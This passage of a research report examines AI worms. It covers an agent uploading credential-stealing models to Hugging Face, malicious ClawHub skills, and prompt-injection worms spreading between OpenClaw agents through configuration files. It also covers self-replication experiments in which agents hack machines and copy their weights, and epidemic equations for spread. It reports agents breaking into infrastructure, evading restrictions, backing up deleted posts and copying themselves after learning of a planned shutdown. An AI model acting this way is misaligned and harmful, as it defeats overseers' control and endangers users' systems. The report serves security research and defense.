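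Fourteen seconds after uploading the model, the agent ran it on its own machine as a test. The program collected the machine's passwords and keys and posted them to a repository on Hugging Face, as it would have done on a victim's machine. The leaked data included the agent's key for its language model, its database password and its list of tasks. JFrog could tell from this data that the agent was ARTEX, a program for attacking computer systems, and that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. The machine was also running a phishing server.

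The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how one part of the loading software would handle them. About five hours after the first model appeared, the same account, now renamed, uploaded a second one and presented it as a version of Mistral. The account's internal ID had not changed, which tied the second model to the first. The second model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. It contained a program that searched for settings that suggest the target was a single model-serving platform.

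Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two models, the nine tests and two places for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

The leaked keys and task list are strong evidence that an agent did the work, but weaker evidence of how much it decided. Someone set ARTEX up and gave it a goal, and JFrog has not identified that person. ThreatRoundup's account leaves open whether the agent or the person chose the new name and target. The uploaded program followed fixed rules, as the npm worms did, but an agent seems to have done the testing and rewriting between versions, which people did for the npm worms. The agent also made a mistake that a careful attacker would have avoided by testing on a machine with no secrets.

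Agents had published on a hub before this. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who say that in May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the hub for the Ruby language, and also attempted to steal API keys. According to OpenAI, the agents were working on harmless tasks.

In July, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a model that OpenAI was testing. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A hub's servers process uploads, so a harmful upload can affect the hub itself before anyone downloads it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. If the intruders had been able to change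 popular models, one break-in could have affected many users.

### Whether any of them copied itself

None of the models and datasets described here copied itself to another repository, so the reproduction number, counted by repository, was zero. An attacker, a researcher or an agent directly uploaded each malicious repository with a known origin.

The programs inside them did have some of what a worm needs. Several stole credentials, which could include publishing tokens like those the npm worms relied on. The November program also wrote to Hugging Face, but only to deliver stolen data, using the attacker's own token.

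The agents come closer to self-propagation but do not reach it. ARTEX published one item after another, but there is no sign that it started a copy of itself on a new machine. Hugging Face reports that in the July intrusion, the agents worked from many short-lived environments, and the software that controlled them moved by itself between public services. The agents also entered several of the company's internal clusters. That is spread within one organization, and Hugging Face does not report that the dataset or the agents copied themselves through the hub.

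Worms may also spread less easily through models than through packages, which are often installed as dependencies that the user never chose. People usually choose a model by name and load it on purpose, so a malicious one reaches fewer of them. The fake OpenAI repository therefore needed a familiar name and a place in the trending list. People do republish modified versions of other people's models, and a harmful file could be carried along, but a person has to make each copy.

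## Instructions that pass from agent to agent through skills and messages

An instruction in plain language can spread whenever agents follow it and pass it on, without having to get a computer to run its code as a malicious package or model does. Researchers have built worms that spread this way in closed tests since 2024. Attackers have put more than a thousand malicious skill packages on ClawHub, but the published reports describe none that copied itself. In this section, "host" means an agent, except in the counts of malicious skills.

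### Why an agent obeys a stranger

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions where a language model will read them, and the model follows them instead of doing what its user asked. The instructions may be in a web page, an email or the output of a tool. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is summarizing a web page and finds hidden instructions there to reveal private information. If the agent treats those instructions as part of its task, it abandons the summary.

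This works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the web page as one long text, and all of it influences what the model writes next. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them. In OpenClaw's default setup, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a stranger's message in a group chat joins the same text as the owner's instructions, and the model alone decides which tools to use.

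An OpenClaw agent can keep an injected instruction after a session ends, whereas a chatbot usually loses it with the conversation. OpenClaw loads the agent's personality and working rules from configuration files at the start of every session, and the agent can edit those files. The model treats an instruction in them as a rule from its owner. A skill's setup instructions can tell the agent to change these files, and OpenClaw does not enforce any limit on such changes.

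### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described the first well-known self-copying prompt in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Matsuoka divides the prompt into three parts: one meant to make the model obey, one that makes the model repeat the whole prompt in its output, and one that does the harm.

Morris II spread between email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve old ones when writing new emails. When an assistant retrieves a message poisoned with the Morris II prompt, the model copies the prompt into the outgoing email, along with private details from the victim's other messages. The recipient's assistant stores that email, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to click a link or open an attachment.

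The researchers tested this in a closed setup with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. At that rate, the outbreak would grow only if each infected assistant sent, on average, more than five messages to uninfected ones before someone cleaned it. Matsuoka stresses that the work shows such a worm is feasible and that nobody observed one on public email systems.

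*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 incidents in which prompts acted as malware and classed three as worms, or self-copying prompts. One of these, a demonstration called AgentHopper, moved between AI coding assistants through the code repositories they worked on.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

A self-copying instruction could reach thousands of agents through ClawHub. Attackers began using ClawHub in January 2026, about two months after OpenClaw's release, but for a simpler purpose than spreading such instructions. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. Another company, Koi Security, disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

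Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, according to SC Media. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi's researchers attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, ClawHavoc.

Antiy CERT found at least 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's records up to February 5, including those ClawHub had already removed. Twelve accounts had uploaded them, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067.

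The security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, according to VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*. The two largest accounts had 334 and 199 skills. The same two accounts top Antiy CERT's list with 677 and 390, about double Acronis's numbers. Antiy CERT may have counted new versions or repeat uploads separately, or Acronis may have done its count after some skills were removed. Because the two lists overlap, adding their totals would count many skills twice.

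Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, or 2%, compared with Koi's 12%. An audit's timing may matter as much as its method, because hundreds of malicious skills appeared in one day and ClawHub was removing them by February 3. Li and colleagues cite a much higher figure, 26.1% of 42,447 skills, but it counts skills with at least one security weakness, many of which could be careless work by honest authors.

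Some skills in Antiy CERT's samples led users to install malware, some opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine, and some stole keys for paid AI services. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* stresses that the attacks Acronis found deceived users and did not compromise the agents themselves. The number of victims is unknown. On February 5, 60 malicious skills from one account were still available and had a total of 14,285 downloads.

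ClawHub then began scanning published skills. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had not been blocked, and OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42's report. Three delivered malware that steals data from Macs. The other two made money from the agents' actions. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list of products after installation. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to drive up the price of a token that the operator had bought cheaply. That scheme needed many agents to follow the same instructions, but Unit 42 does not report that the agents recruited one another.

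A July campaign with over 1.7 million installations resembled the npm worms more closely. Li and colleagues report that it stole package-manager tokens from developers' computers and build servers, but they do not describe any republishing.

None of these reports describes a skill that published copies of itself or told agents to recommend it to others. According to Antiy CERT, the ClawHavoc attackers registered as developers and uploaded their own skills in bulk, so the reproduction number per skill was apparently zero. Li and colleagues do write that ClawHavoc "compromised" at least 1,184 skills, which could suggest that it spread into existing ones as Shai-Hulud did.

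### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an infected agent could take over the attacker's role. Their work first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) still cites it under that title. They ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one machine, each with its own configuration, and let them communicate only through a simulated message channel.

An infected agent tried to infect another by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill or sending the full instruction in a message. The instruction was meant to make an agent do one of three harmful things: collect information about the machine, waste its computing power or take further orders from an outside server. The researchers tested every combination of route and harm 50 times with each of five language models, 2,250 trials in total. They prepared the first infected agent, the web pages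 and the skills, then left the agents to act on their own.

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, meaning the instruction got into the victim's configuration file, ran after a restart and appeared in what the victim later sent to others.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
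| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nearly nine in ten skills. Instructions are less suspicious in a skill because a skill is meant to contain them. However, the researchers list preinstalled skills among the parts they prepared, so the 82% rate probably doesn't measure whether an agent would choose and install the skill on the real ClawHub. The worm would also have to get past the hub's checks there.

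At least some models apparently reacted to what they were instructed to do, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depended only on the route and not on the harm. Average success rates differed little between harms, from 57% to 69%, but some detailed results varied much more. When GLM-5 received direct messages, 62% of trials succeeded if the instruction was to collect information and only 16% if it was to take orders from an outside server.

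Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. The infected agent could make up to three attempts in each trial, and the average success rate across the five models was about 46% on the first attempt alone.

#### Chains of infection

The main trials checked whether a victim sent the instruction out, but not whether the next agent accepted it. To test that, the researchers started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. The longest chains might have continued if the experiment hadn't stopped at five hops.

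Direct messages did worse because the model had to write the instruction out again at every hop. The wording became vaguer and less forceful until an agent either didn't act on it or didn't pass it on. A link or skill name avoids this because each new victim gets the original text.

In this experiment, the route that worked best was also the one that a hub could most easily cut off, because deleting the one web page or skill stops new infections by that route, whereas a retold instruction has no central copy to delete.

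#### A different agent program

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on Hermes Agent, a similar open-source program. The original version did not work there, so they adapted the skill route and ran it 60 times with Minimax, the most compliant of their models. It succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills when it installs them and reads a skill's full contents only when it needs that skill, so an infected agent may never run the instruction. These features lowered the success rate, but the weakness is not unique to OpenClaw.

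### Agents that carry the worm without running it

An agent can pass on a worm's instruction without ever running the harmful command in it. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". With Kimi, the instruction got into the configuration file in 65% of trials, but the harmful command ran in only 48%, because the model often refused it after the restart. Kimi passed the instruction on in 55% of trials.

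They then tested OpenClaw's own security settings with four of the models. One group of settings restricts or blocks the commands an agent can run. Another, sandbox isolation, confines the agent's tools to a temporary environment and discards any files they change there when the session ends.

| Stage | Default settings | Commands restricted | Sandbox isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction enters the configuration file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
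| Harmful command runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the instruction on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harm but barely affected the copying, because OpenClaw writes files with a different tool from the one that runs commands. The agent could still add the instruction to its own configuration and keep infecting other agents, while its owner would see nothing wrong. If the owner later relaxed the restriction, the harmful command could run too. Isolation stopped both the harm and the copying because the agent's change never reached the real configuration file.

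The paper's overall success rate is zero under both defenses because a trial counts as a success only if all three stages happen. That number is misleading for anyone trying to stop an epidemic, for whom the relevant measure is the rate at which agents pass the instruction on.

Isolation helps only if people turn it on. In April 2026 the researchers collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub and managed to parse 82 of them. None had isolation on, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but a login does not stop an instruction that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined.

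These files are a weak sample of the more than 40,000 OpenClaw agents then active. Many were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files originally collected came from active deployments. If one in ten deployments used isolation, a random sample of 14 would still include none of them almost a quarter of the time. Even so, isolation was probably rare, since the templates didn't turn it on either.

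Inconvenience may be part of the reason. One user, who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's commands, switched to a weaker setting. Isolation could also be inconvenient because it presumably discards even the configuration changes that the owner wanted to keep. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn isolation on by default.

### Whether a warning is enough

An easier defense is to add a warning to the agent's configuration. Zhang and colleagues tested three warnings, based on advice that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside text as information rather than instructions lowered it to 53%, and an explicit rule against changing its own configuration at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%.

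Even with the strictest warning, the injection succeeded in half of the skill trials. The model often read the warning and the injected instruction in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the injected one. The exact percentages are uncertain because each result for a route comes from only 20 trials.

A warning seems to have had a much larger effect in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL that also examined text spreading through a configuration file the agent can edit. One paragraph of warning cut the spread to almost nothing, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). The two studies used different texts and test setups, so neither result shows how well a warning would work in general.

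*Mind Viruses*, like AgentWorm, found that the configuration file was important. When agents saved the text in another file, it spread much less, because they often overlooked or dismissed it at the next start. The choice of model mattered here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. The first agent in the chain found the text already in its configuration, deleted it and warned the next agent. AgentWorm's five models did not include any from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so its 63% figure can't be generalized to all agents.

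The studies differ on how changes in wording affect an instruction over time. In AgentWorm, the changes weakened it. *Mind Viruses* also found changes, but it reported some evidence that, over longer runs, selection favored versions that spread better. If that holds up, harmful changes would slow an outbreak at first but wouldn't reliably end it, because one improved version could replace many failed ones.

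Developers can also train models to resist such instructions. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its other models in tests, had found self-copying prompt injections (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but only in simulations. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist them. It already uses GPT-Red's attacks in training and reports a sixfold reduction in failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. Such training protects only agents that run the newer models, and owners of OpenClaw agents choose which model their agents run.

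### Outside the laboratory

AgentWorm tested agents that used default settings and had no people watching them. Zhang and colleagues note that other messages on real channels could distract an agent from the harmful one, and that a person might notice the strange request and step in. Some owners restrict what their agents can do, and messaging services may cut or filter long messages. The researchers also used fixed wording and did not test how much each part contributed. They expect slower spread and lower success rates on real networks, and the same caution applies to the epidemic projection they based on these results.

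Agents have already exchanged text in public without an attacker starting it. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were apparently supposed to read the internet but not write to it. From mid-June 2026 they exchanged answers to their tasks on a large scale, and they shared ways around their restrictions. Some later agents used answers left by earlier ones. When a human moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backups.

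The study's four researchers call it preliminary. They saw only what the agents had posted, and OpenAI said it had no chance to review the report before publication. Xinhua does not report any post that told its readers to copy it. Still, the agents used the wiki as a shared memory and took up advice that other agents had written there, and at first nobody was there to interrupt them.

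## Agents that copy themselves and run their own model

Unlike an instruction passed between agents, an agent that copies its own model to each new machine does not depend on models that other people run. Researchers have shown such copying in closed tests since 2024, first on machines they gave the agent and later on machines it had to break into. In this section, "host" means a computer.

### What the agent needs

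To copy itself and keep running, an agent needs access to a new machine, a copy of its program, a model to reason with and enough computing power to run that model. The program carries out the model's decisions, for example by running a command, and returns the results to the model.

Open hubs supply both the agent's program and its model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with open-source agent programs. The machine an agent copies itself to also needs general software for running models, which package hubs distribute. Hubs can hardly withhold any of this, because nearly everyone who downloads it has an honest use for it.

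Agents have to get access and computing power from elsewhere. An infected package can open a machine to an attacker, as the npm worms showed, but the agents in these tests got in by other routes, and Guan and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks through software suppliers from their tests. Computing power is harder to find. The largest model that Air's team copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Smaller models ran on a single GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers that do would be the main obstacle outside a test.

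A language model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent with file system access can copy the file that holds them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that such a copy is perfect, so the model replicates without evolving. The program around the model can still change. The University of Toronto worm rewrote its own code several times to get around security controls inside the test environment, although nobody had told it to improve itself.

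In most of the successful runs by Air's team, the agent copied the model's weights directly from the old machine to the new one, and the copy then needed nothing from outside. In a smaller number, the agent decided on its own to download the weights from Hugging Face. A hub could in principle detect or refuse such a download, but it has no part in a direct transfer.

### Copying onto machines already provided

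The early tests did not require the agent to break into another machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) put 32 models into the same agent program and gave each one the login details for a second machine. The agent had to move its files there, find and install any missing software, and start both the model and the program. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a message.

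Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, built on a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range PC, succeeded three times. Ten trials give only rough estimates of these rates, since seven successes would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 40% and 90%. Still, models that scored higher on a general benchmark clearly succeeded more often.

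OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring conclusions by testing individual steps. Pan and colleagues argued that those tests had probably not brought out the models' full ability. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, also tests the steps separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying in place. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This scoring is lenient, because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries, while an agent that copies itself has to get every step right in a single run.

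Success rates depend heavily on how self-replication is defined. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, tested eight models on five tasks each and recorded 26 passes out of 40 (65%). The tasks involved copying program files and keeping processes running, but none required the agent to move a model's weights, so the pass rate can't be compared with Pan's figures.

In most of these tests, people told the agents to copy themselves, so the results measure ability, not inclination. However, Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that someone planned to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though the success rate it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

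Anthropic and OpenAI both gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules over roughly the same period. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### Three hops

Air's team at the AI safety group Palisade Research added the break-in in May 2026. The agent had to gain control of a second machine, install a model and the agent program there, and get the new model to answer requests. The researchers varied the model, the target and the wording of the task across more than 1,000 runs.

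The table gives the results for the first target. The number before "B" in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | What it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
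| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |

The headline figure of 81% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 successfully installed a Qwen model, not a copy of itself. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, where the agent cannot access their weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. Qwen would then have had to make the next hop, at its own much lower success rate. Air and colleagues present these runs as an estimate of what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up. The rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

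The right column to use depends on the threat. Someone who releases such an agent on purpose can restart it after a refusal, so the higher figures are closer to what that person would see. Refusals were also inconsistent. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% in the third stage.

Copying the model was often harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse but produced a working copy in only six. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen gained control in 64% of its runs and had a second agent do the copying, but in most cases that agent never found the model files. The targets were easy to break into, though, so breaking in might be the harder step on a well-maintained server.

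#### Copies that made copies

To test whether a copy could repeat the process, the researchers saved a successful one and attacked another machine from it. In runs without a refusal, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded 19% of the time at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The weights were identical and each stage had different targets, so the fall isn't evidence that copies get worse. At these rates, only about one chain in a thousand would get through all three hops if an agent had a single try at each.

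A more realistic trial used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction and left it alone. It installed itself on the second machine and passed on the instruction, and the copies did the same until the model was running on all four, which took two hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the last copy, which could have continued.

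That chain shows that three hops are possible, but not how often they succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate held at every hop, about one three-hop chain in 27 would succeed with one try per hop. At that rate, a copy's reproduction number stays below one unless the copy makes more than three attempts on suitable machines before someone removes it.

The agents also had help that a real attacker's agent would lack. They knew each target's address in advance, and every target had a GPU, one simple weakness and no defenses. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That description seems fair, but such a worm can still spread if its copies work.

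### The Toronto worm

The worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 had to find its own targets. They tested it on a network of 33 virtual machines that represented a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one machine and let it work for seven days without help.

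On average, the agent correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 machines per run, gained full control of 23.1 and left a working copy on 20.4. The copies also copied themselves, reaching 5.1 generations on average and seven in the two runs that went furthest.

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses the worm had identified. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is correct for the whole network.

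Single attempts failed more often than these totals suggest. The worm gained full control in 44% of attempts, and 88% of those successes led to a working copy. Most failures to gain control came from mistakes in the model's code, not from bad plans. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, since another copy could try later with a different plan when one gave up on a machine. The copies also shared what they learned and reserved targets so that two wouldn't attack the same machine at once.

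Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm could look up public advisories while it ran, and it gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Worms with fixed logic can't exploit newly published weaknesses unless someone sends them new code.

The model made so many mistakes when installing itself that the researchers built special tools for that step and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. The 88% therefore reflects their engineering as well as the model's ability.

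#### Why growth was roughly linear

The Toronto worm's average count rose in roughly a straight line and then flattened, whereas an outbreak normally speeds up at first because every new copy also searches for targets. Guan and colleagues attribute the flattening to the limited size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining machines.

Two features of the test probably explain the straight line. The copies tended to compromise the easy machines first, so they faced harder targets as their number grew. They also shared a fixed supply of computing power, which could handle about ten requests to the model at a time in each run. Beyond that, extra copies would mostly have lengthened the queue. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread could add to its own supply, and its growth might then speed up, unless it had to compete for those GPUs.

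The worm took about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. ChainDrop, which follows fixed rules, infected over 400 packages in under four hours. Packages and machines aren't the same unit, but the gap is large enough to show that reasoning slows a worm's spread.

#### Whether the model itself was copied

In the seven-day runs, the worm copied its program but not its model. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they kept the model on a shared pool of servers outside the test network. Every copy passed its requests back through its parent copies to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool.

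This matters for the claim that the worm has no single point of failure. The design lets several machines run the model, but in these runs, disconnecting the first machine would presumably have cut every copy off from the model. The arrangement may also have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with only one GPU.

The researchers tested the missing step separately on the network's five GPU machines. They gave the worm full access at the start, so the test measured only copying. In 32 attempts, it installed the model, got it running and started a new copy of itself 22 times, or 68.8%. Simpler copying, which relied on the shared pool, succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the same machines. Most of the difference came from the extra software that a local model needs, and better preparation could probably remove much of it.

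The evidence for a worm that runs its own model comes from two tests, one showing spread across a network and the other showing that the model can move to a new GPU. The chain of four rented machines is the better demonstration of both together, but it covered only three easy targets.

### Whether the result is too low or too high

Guan and colleagues left out anything that would help the worm hide or resist removal, so it did not disguise its code, encrypt its communications or delete its traces. They also kept it from using stolen keys to commercial models or cloud services. A criminal would have no reason to impose these limits, so a real worm would probably do better than the one in the test.

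The worm's lack of stealth is a weak reason to think the result too low. Nobody was defending the test network, so hiding could not have gained the worm any more machines there. The missing stealth matters only for predictions about defended networks, where the worm as built would have been fairly easy to notice. The choice of model is a better reason, because most of the failures came from faulty code and newer models write better code.

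The opposing argument is that real networks would slow the worm a great deal. Every machine in the test had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and every machine could reach every other. None ran antivirus software, an active firewall or a program that watches for intruders. About 39% of the worm's attempts produced a working copy. As a rough illustration, if only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the worm had chosen its targets at random, that rate would have dropped to about 4%, and the worm would have spent most of its computing power on machines it couldn't enter. Many companies also divide their networks so that a captured machine can reach only a few others.

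It is less clear how much time defenders would have. Guan and colleagues note that a worm this slow leaves more time to respond than one that repeats a fixed attack. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes their agents needed for each copy with the median of ten days that a company takes to detect an intrusion. Their agents were quicker mainly because they had easy targets at known addresses. But even the slower worm spread through half of its network in five days, so a company that took ten days to detect it would be too late to stop it from spreading that far.

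On an ordinary company network, the worm as built would probably fall well short of 20.4 out of 33. The result is a much weaker guide to how a worm with a newer model and some ability to hide would do. That worm would make fewer mistakes and lose fewer copies to defenders, but it would still have to find vulnerable machines, and none of these experiments measured how often it would find them.

### Smaller models and cheaper machines

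The need for a large GPU is the strongest limit so far, but tests Anthropic published in October 2026 suggest it is weakening. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual tasks in self-replication but could not reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic projected that they might be able to by the end of 2026.

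GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did complete the process in a simplified test with some security measures removed. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. As with Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 did the work but copied a different model. Since small models can't yet complete the process reliably, the copies would probably have struggled to keep spreading without GLM-5.2.

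Anthropic's researchers also found that copies did better when earlier generations left them notes on problems they had solved. The success rate for installing a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Agents can therefore improve from one generation to the next through their notes, even if their weights are identical.

In another experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model by hand across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of replies per target. If each reply were 500 tokens long, one group of boxes would take about 21 minutes to produce a single reply and more than four days to produce 300.

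A large number of devices could make up for some of that. At its peak, Kimwolf was a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. The researchers calculated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, though with the combined computing power of only about 40 high-end GPUs. The copies would be spread across a great many homes, so nobody could switch them all off in one place.

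### Outside a test

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an agent that spread outside a test by copying itself and its own model. At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) still treated this as a future development in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. The nearest case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The models involved used stolen credentials, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), but the published accounts do not describe them installing copies of themselves.

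The lack of reports is better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one. An agent that copies a model leaves signs, such as very large file transfers and unexpected GPU use, which would be hard to miss across thousands of infected machines. They would be easier to overlook on a few machines, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models between servers.

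## The equations of spread, and when an outbreak grows or dies out

Whether an outbreak grows depends on the attack's success rate, such as AgentWorm's 63%, how many other hosts each infected host contacts, and how quickly defenders clean infected hosts. Epidemiologists combine these quantities in a few short equations, which researchers have applied to computer viruses since the early 1990s. The equations work for any kind of host. In this section, "host" means an agent in the AgentWorm figures and a package in the npm figures, unless noted otherwise.

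### The SIS model

The SIS model divides hosts into susceptible and infected ones. Infected hosts infect susceptible ones, and a host that defenders clean becomes susceptible again at once. The model needs four symbols:

- N is the total number of hosts.
- I is the number infected at a given moment.
- β (beta) is the number of new infections one infected host would cause per day if all the others were uninfected. It equals the number of contacts per day times the chance that a contact succeeds.
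- γ (gamma) is the removal rate, the share of infections that defenders clear per day.

Some contacts are wasted on hosts that already carry the infection. If hosts meet at random, this happens in a share I/N of contacts, so one infected host causes β(1 − I/N) new infections a day, and all of them together cause βI(1 − I/N). Meanwhile, defenders clear γI. The number of infected hosts therefore changes at the rate

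dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Early in an outbreak, I/N is close to zero and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infections grows exponentially if β is larger than γ and shrinks if β is smaller. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average and causes up to β new ones each day, so the reproduction number is R = β/γ and the threshold for growth is R = 1. Above that threshold, the number of infections at first doubles every 0.69/(β − γ) days.

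Growth slows as more contacts are wasted. It stops when new infections only replace the ones that defenders clear, which happens when β(1 − I/N) = γ. Solving this for I gives the endemic level, at which the infection can persist indefinitely:

I* = N(1 − γ/β) = N(1 − 1/R)

The invented account worm from the first section makes 40 contacts a day and succeeds in one of every hundred, so its β is 0.4. If defenders clear a fifth of infections each day, R is 2, and the outbreak doubles every three and a half days at first, then levels off with half of all accounts infected. If they clear half of infections each day, β is smaller than γ and the outbreak halves about once a week.

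The endemic share is also the share of hosts that would have to be immune to prevent the outbreak. If a share v of hosts is immune, β falls to β(1 − v), which is below γ when v exceeds 1 − 1/R. With R at 2, protecting half of the accounts would be enough.

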